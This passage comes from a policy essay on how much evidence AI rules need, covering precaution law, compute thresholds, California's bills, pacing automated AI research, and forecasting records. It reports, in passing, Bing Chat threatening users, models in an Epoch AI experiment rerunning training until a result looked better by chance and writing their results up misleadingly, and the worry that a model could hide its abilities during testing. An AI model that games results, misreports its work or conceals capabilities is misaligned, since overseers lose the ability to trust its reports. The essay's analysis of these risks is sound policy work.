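"Artificial intelligence" was aspirational too. John McCarthy used the phrase in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and for decades people applied it to programs that were not intelligent in any ordinary sense. Readers got used to this, and they may get used to "Super Intelligence" as well. But because of the looser use, researchers who still meant a machine with general human abilities eventually needed another term, AGI. If "superintelligence" comes to mean all software that makes predictions, people who want to discuss machines that surpass us will again need a new term, and will have to explain it to readers who think the existing one is enough.

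The progress is a reason to give some systems a stronger name, but the order applies that name to all of them. Agencies could have kept "AI" as the general term and reported which models now outperform the best human experts, and on which tasks.

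## When a rule may rest on an ability not yet shown

A law based on a bad forecast is harder to undo than an official's statement repeating one, because companies will have spent money to comply and agencies will have hired people to enforce it. But if lawmakers wait until someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, they may have too little time to write a law.

Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI abilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Lawmakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions" or harmful ones, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say which mistake is worse.

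Whether to pass a rule before an ability has been shown depends on what the rule costs, how much damage it would prevent, and how likely that damage is. Suppose a rule costs companies £50 million a year and would prevent an attack that does £2 billion of damage. Waiting a year is cheaper only if the chance of an attack in that year is below 2.5%. Waiting has a further benefit if better evidence arrives in the meantime. If nobody is collecting any, lawmakers will face the same choice a year later with the same information. Much of the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is about who should collect the evidence and whether the law should require them to.

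### Evidence first, or rules that produce it

In the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They proposed four milestones: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, says that policy should also help to generate evidence. It treats disagreement among experts as a reason for governments to generate that evidence faster.

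Some people want stronger evidence before a rule is made. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI meaningless, since there are no past data to calibrate them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study harms more when they can measure them in a laboratory. There is also no record of an unprecedented failure before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine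 successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write dangers down, in case the documents turn up in court. A government that waits for evidence may be waiting for something that companies can withhold or avoid producing. Companies can also supply too much information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

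Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation as soon as possible. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted at least part of 14 of these, while the United States had only one in place.

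Casper and colleagues' case is weaker where they compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, and cigarette companies denied it. The evidence for many catastrophic AI abilities was thin in 2024, regardless of who pointed this out. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the essay's seventeen authors had business ties that they did not disclose. That is a good reason to check those authors' claims, but it does not refute them.

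The two sides are closer on process rules than their tone suggests. Bommasani's high standard applies to highly committal policy, and a duty to register a model requires little commitment. The remaining disagreement is about cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without estimating it, and 15 duties together would cost more than one, especially for a small company. Bommasani and Casper both later joined the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' report.

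### Precaution in EU law

European judges have had to decide how much evidence a ban needs. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proved that this would happen. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, challenged the ban in court, and the Court of First Instance rejected all its claims in September 2002, according to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme.

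The judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, allows officials to act without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious. But they may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", resting on "mere conjecture" that nobody has verified scientifically. They must first carry out a risk assessment of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They then decide separately what to do about the risk, weighing the other interests at stake and considering milder measures.

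Applied to AI, this test would sort the four statuses roughly as follows:

- **Demonstrated** abilities would pass, though a court would still want evidence about the other steps in the threat model.
- **Inferred** abilities would usually pass if the indirect evidence was sound. Pfizer's antibiotic was a case of this kind, because officials inferred a danger to people partly from what happened in animals.
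- **Projected** abilities would pass or fail depending on what supported the projection. A measured trend with a stated margin of error gives a risk assessor something to examine. Von der Leyen's "next year" rested on executives' opinions and would probably have counted as conjecture.
- **Hypothetical** abilities would fail as grounds for a ban. A government could still pay for research into them.

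This goes beyond what the judges decided. The antibiotic was already on sale, and a court might demand more evidence to uphold a ban on something that nobody has built. The test also binds the EU's institutions but not, for example, California's legislature. Still, it is a sensible standard for anyone, because it involves assessing how well a claim is supported, without requiring proof.

### Three ways of writing the rule

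Lawmakers who are unsure about a projection can make a rule depend less on it in three ways, each of which fails differently. They can use a proxy, which is something easy to measure that is presumed to indicate the ability. They can write a conditional rule, which takes effect only when a model passes a test. Or they can require developers to test their models and report the results.

| Type of rule | If the ability comes later than projected, or never | If it comes sooner |
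|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Developers of harmless models carry the burden | Dangerous models below the threshold escape |
| Conditional | Testing costs money, but the main duties never start | The duties start late if the test misses the ability |
| Duty to test and report | Companies write reports that nobody needed | Officials know about the danger but may lack the power to act |

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold. A great advantage of this kind of threshold is that even before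 training starts, when there is no model to test, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use.

However, the amount of computing needed for a given ability changes. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. If better methods cut the training needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds each year, a threshold set at exactly the right level would be nine times too high after two years. Casper and colleagues accept that computing is a poor proxy for risk but say it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well. That defence is weaker now than it was in early 2025, because the AI Security Institute now tests leading models. But a rough threshold still does little harm when it is used to decide who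 has to register or run tests.

Conditional rules, often called "if-then" commitments, require a developer to take certain precautions if its model can do a certain thing. Companies have voluntarily adopted many of these in their safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025. People who disagree about when an ability will arrive can agree on such a rule because it requires little until then. But the rule relies on tests to detect the ability, and a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A rule can instead take effect unless tests rule the ability out, as with Anthropic's precautionary treatment of Claude Opus 4, but it will then take effect more often when there is no danger.

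A duty to test and report requires the fewest assumptions about the future, but a report alone does not stop anything. If a report is alarming, officials need a legal power to respond. Without one, they may use a law written for other purposes, as the US government did with its export order in June 2026.

### California's two bills

In 2024, before settling for a lighter rule, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, test their models and be able to shut them down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Some members of Congress had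 urged the veto, writing that there was little scientific evidence of such harms from advanced models. Newsom also objected to using training cost and computation as a proxy for danger, arguing that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 still uses a proxy, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models it covers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid the release of a model because of what it might do.

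Newsom's demand for evidence was a fair objection to SB 1047's limit on releases, which could have kept useful models off the market if lawmakers had overestimated the danger. But it was a poor objection to the bill's testing duties, because they would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. SB 53 has the opposite weakness, since it gives California no clear way to keep a model from the public even if the developer reports that the model came close to causing a disaster.

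### Pacing AI that does AI research

The hardest current case is AI that automates AI research. If AI systems could develop their own successors without people (recursive self-improvement), their abilities might grow too fast for anyone to test properly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and other major developers backed him. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

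In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Amodei still thinks a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals got a chilly reception outside his company.

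The risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would produce evidence, so lawmakers could justify them even if self-improvement were far off. The speed limit needs a stronger justification. Its supporters often conflate three claims: that AI does much of the work in AI companies, that it has sped up progress, and that it can do research without people or soon will be able to.

### How much of the work AI does

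In September, Anthropic published figures on its own AI research and development (R&D) in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

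Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The rise in automation since February is striking, but it would be more convincing if outsiders had rated a sample of the same tasks.

The figure also doesn't show how much faster the work goes. If every task took equally long, and Claude finished its 26% instantly without helping on anything else, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because supervising it takes time.

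### Whether progress has sped up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed-up directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusual access to internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI's contribution was probably the main reason. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). News reports can easily leave out this range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the claim that the company develops AI "around twice as quickly" as a year ago.

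Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind the conclusion. METR's access makes its assessment more credible than the company's own, but the speed-up is still an inference from an index of test scores and from documents that readers cannot see.

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version that took effect in July, already has a conditional rule that depends on the pace of progress. Its threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation is the cause. Anthropic told investors in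 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, though she works at METR and neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version.

The published evidence cannot settle this, because the range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2. The baselines may also differ. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been speeding up research a little. So even a condition that looks exact can leave the company to decide whether it has been met. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's earlier report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

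Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Suppose more computing and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four with no extra growth in computing, methods have to contribute three units, or three times as much. If better methods depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, tripling their contribution takes about nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The two figures are close, but METR's earlier research found that people are bad at answering such questions, so the match is weaker support for her estimate than it appears.

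Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She presents this as a projection, and it depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, which a single year's estimate cannot establish.

### Whether AI can do research alone

Tests of complete research projects have had less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

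On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote up their results misleadingly. Companies that use AI to measure their own automation could be misled in the same way.

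Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but did not fully solve the task. They had probably seen the human paper in training, and Astra got its score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, so the improvement is poor evidence that newer models are more inventive. The experiment also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

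Other tests suggest the same. In a July study, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress that was getting harder to measure. When models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

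These results don't contradict METR's estimate. Epoch AI tested public models working alone, while METR studied a company whose researchers choose the questions and use stronger internal models for the rest of the work. AI can double a company's pace even when people still supply the judgement.

### What the evidence would support

A law that took effect only when AI could do research without people would not apply yet, even if the pace of progress at Anthropic has already doubled. If the danger lies in speed, full automation is the wrong trigger. A law that took effect when the pace doubled would fit the danger better, but someone other than the company would have to decide when it applied.

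The speed limit would probably pass the Pfizer test. The speed-up is an inference from a serious assessment, and the fear that it will continue is more than conjecture. A permanent ban based on a prediction of superintelligence within a year would have much weaker support. The limit could also prove too strict or too weak. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months and does no useful work while it waits, a 90-day delay would stretch each cycle to nine months and cut its pace by a third. If the projections are too high, patients might wait longer for medicines that AI helps to discover, with no gain in safety. If they are too low, 90 days may not be enough to test a model that can hide its abilities.

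The strongest case now is for a duty to report, because it would help settle the other questions. METR saw Anthropic's data only because the company agreed, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Casper and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers publish redacted documents and give the authorities complete ones. Under such a rule, Anthropic could keep its methods from competitors, and officials could check whether its pace had doubled.

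## The opposite error: abilities dismissed or foreseen too late

If lawmakers expect an AI ability in 2035 and it arrives in 2027, their rule will take effect too late, however carefully they weighed the evidence. Forecasters with excellent records in other fields have predicted that AI abilities would arrive later than they did. Critics have also treated a company's false claim to have an ability as a sign that the ability was far away.

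### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier contests. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

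The table gives the probability that each group assigned to each outcome that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last three rows concern benchmark scores.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
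| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone proves little. Four results in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, though they aren't fully independent because they all resulted from the same improvement in language models.

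The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so their forecasts don't show that experts underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters could not beat a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The no-change program did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who has learned to expect little change will therefore do well on most subjects, but that habit may have caused the errors about AI. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament doesn't vindicate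 people who fear extinction.

Forecasts for 2025 made closer to the date were more accurate. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some respondents had stressed how hard Cybench was instead of extending the trend in scores.

The institute's newer panel made year-end forecasts that were nearly reached while the survey was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result until then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters.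 On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

More than four-fifths of the growth that experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey began, so the panel was partly forecasting an ability that already existed but that METR had not yet reported.

The same panel is much more cautious about AGI, which the survey defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Nobody can score that forecast yet. Over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much.

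### Ten Erdős problems and one conjecture

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

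Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

The episode did show that GPT-5 could find existing solutions to old problems. This saves real work, because such solutions can sit for decades in papers that specialists have forgotten. But Weil's readers understood him to mean that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics, and nothing it had done on those ten problems supported that.

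Seven months later an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found that the number of pairs can grow substantially faster, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in May 2026.

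Other results followed quickly:

- By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to check.
- In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI said that it had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, the next day.
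- In early November, The Quantum Insider reported that the start-up Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers.
- Later that month came a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

None of this makes Weil's post true. His claim was about what GPT-5 had supposedly already done on ten particular problems, and a different model's proof of a different result in 2026 has no bearing on it. The people who corrected him were right, and would have been even if the unit distance proof had arrived the following week.

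Weil's mistake was still poor evidence about what AI would do in the next year. Suppose a reader had put the chance of AI settling a famous open problem within a year at 30%, then raised it to 60% after reading Weil's post. When the post proved false, the estimate should have gone back to about 30%, because the reader had learned that someone at OpenAI described a search result carelessly but had learned very little about the next model.

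The estimate could reasonably drop a little further, since a company with real proofs to announce has less need of doubtful ones. If such a mistake is one and a half times as likely when the breakthrough is more than a year away, the estimate falls to about 22%. Bringing it close to zero would take much stronger evidence, such as a series of serious attempts in which newer models did no better than older ones.

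Better evidence was available in October 2025. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 57% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics questions, had each been solved by at least one model. These results didn't show that AI could do original research, because the benchmark problems had known answers. But unlike Weil's post, they gave sceptics something to extrapolate from.

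### What a trend line supports

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. To measure task length, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

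Under the formula that METR (2026) sets out, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon is therefore not a wall, with certain success on one side and failure on the other. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

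METR has spent much effort correcting misreadings of its time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each comes with full instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

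In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors added more warnings. The reported horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and METR's tests are too small to measure reliability that high.

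He still defended the slope, which gives the doubling time. The doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remained untested.

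Even a well-estimated growth rate in AI time horizons can be misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one.

### Measured points and the extended line

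In 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months over six years. The four-month doubling that Newsroom America attributes to the original plot was not the long-run figure. METR extended the seven-month trend and projected that AI would be able to complete tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, around 2030.

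Progress has been faster. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added much longer tasks because METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its previous task set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

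GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, published in August 2025, allows a rough comparison of the two rates. Fifteen months of growth from that figure gives about 10 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, as in the long-run trend, and about 41 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. The measured result, presumably at the usual 50% success rate, is close to 41 hours. A cautious reader who trusted only the long-run trend would have been about four times too low.

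A forecast of slower growth has not come true so far either. Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a larger share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no slowdown, though 2027 is still to come.

Any horizon beyond a working week (40 hours) is a projection. A working year (about 2,000 hours) is 5.6 doublings further, which puts it in mid-2028 at the recent rate and early 2030 at the older one. The graph doesn't show which rate will last, so choosing between those dates requires an assumption. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four different curves fit the existing points equally well but gave different forecasts.

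It is also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. People who work on something for a year talk to colleagues and managers, and METR's note says its tasks included no such interaction. A model might therefore be able to do a year's worth of solitary programming but not replace a programmer for a year.

### How far the trend reaches into ordinary work

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the measured horizons are a poor guide to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. The estimated frontier horizon he used for 1 September, 26.7 hours at 80% success, was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

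The gap is enormous, but some of it comes from how the comparison was made. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on other benchmarks into METR's units. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Staff also give AI a different mix of tasks, some of which may be impossible for anyone. METR had always said that horizons would differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam's data are a strong reason not to read the graph as a forecast of when AI will do people's jobs, but they do little to undermine it as a record of METR's own tests.

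Models show the same weakness in work that depends on judgement. In METR's November tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two strongest available, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees. These results, and Epoch AI's experiment in which models failed to match a human-designed training method, give a sceptic in late 2026 good evidence that models still fall short at open-ended work.

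### "Normal technology" against AI 2027

Two works from April 2025 came to represent the expectations that AI will change society slowly or quickly. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the change will take decades, as it did with electricity, because institutions are slow to adopt new tools where mistakes could do serious harm. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that summer.

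The scenario's dates can be compared with events.

| What *AI 2027* expected | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | August 2025 | Late: the best score was about 75% |
| An 80% time horizon of 4 hours | End of 2025 | Late: 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Large US military contracts with AI companies | Late 2026 | Early: contracts worth $800 million in summer 2025 |
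| AI doubles the pace of AI research | 2027 | Perhaps early: METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 |

The first two comparisons come from a forum thread in August 2025, where tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's horizons in *tdko's Shortform*. Another user called them strong evidence against the scenario's curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon that year. He was right about 2025, but Mythos Preview reached 7.4 times that horizon the following spring, so his conclusion would have been wrong without the words "this year".

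On the last row, Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate as putting the world several months ahead of the scenario. His reading rests on a very rough estimate for one company, and METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The scenario looked too fast in 2025, and on this measure it now looks about right or slightly slow. On the real work in Naam's data, however, the scenario's curve was still more than 100 times too high.

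Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are harder to score because they gave few dates. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of Metaculus's four quarterly contests from July 2024 to June 2025. These results support the prediction about forecasting for that year's models, but later models may do better.

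They also thought there were relatively few real tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. The proofs of 2026 count against this, since they settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But in mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check the result, so developers can train models by trial and error. The prediction may hold up better for work that depends heavily on judgement, which models still do badly.

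Whether their claim about slow adoption holds depends on how one measures adoption. They noted that hospitals and courts mostly use decades-old statistical methods for high-stakes predictions. The AI Futures Project answered with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Both can be true, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has adopted AI in one sense, even if the hospital's official procedure has not changed. Measures of use also differ among the general public. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

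The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get its opponents to commit to a timeline. It guessed that they meant 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electricity. An undated prediction of slow progress is as hard to test as an undated warning. The AI Futures Project's own forecast is also less precise than the title "AI 2027" suggests. It expected AI to start improving itself in the next 2 to 10 years, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove it wrong.

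The two sides disagree most about what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is really zero. Their example is an asteroid that was estimated to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth until astronomers took more measurements. The AI Futures Project took this as advice to give such risks low priority, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly recommend this in their essay. It replied that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

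The AI Futures Project compared such reasoning with early March 2020, when some commentators expected COVID-19 to stay limited because most feared epidemics do. Others saw how fast cases were multiplying and correctly expected it to spread widely. One example cannot show that rapid growth usually continues, and the AI Futures Project conceded that other scares had come to nothing. Forecasts should therefore depend on the kind of evidence available in each case. Researchers have now measured years of growth in AI's performance on checkable tasks, so "most things don't change much" is a poor reason to expect that growth to stop.

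### Dating a dismissal

The opinion that "AI cannot do original mathematics" was common in October 2025 and defensible for the models people could use then, but it was false by May 2026. Epoch AI avoided this problem in the newsletter that reported the FrontierMath figures by writing in the headline that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach for "today's models". The claim is dated and limited to one test and the models of the time, so later models can't make it wrong.

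The scientists who asked Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast could fairly have complained in November 2025 that the executives the Commission cited had offered no test of human reasoning that models at the time passed. She would then also have known what evidence to look for in 2026.

Naming the system tested matters because published measurements lag behind model releases. METR says its list does not include all of the most capable models, and after its May update the list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which was already public. Anyone who took the highest figure on the list as the limit of what AI could do was assuming that METR had had time to test every model.

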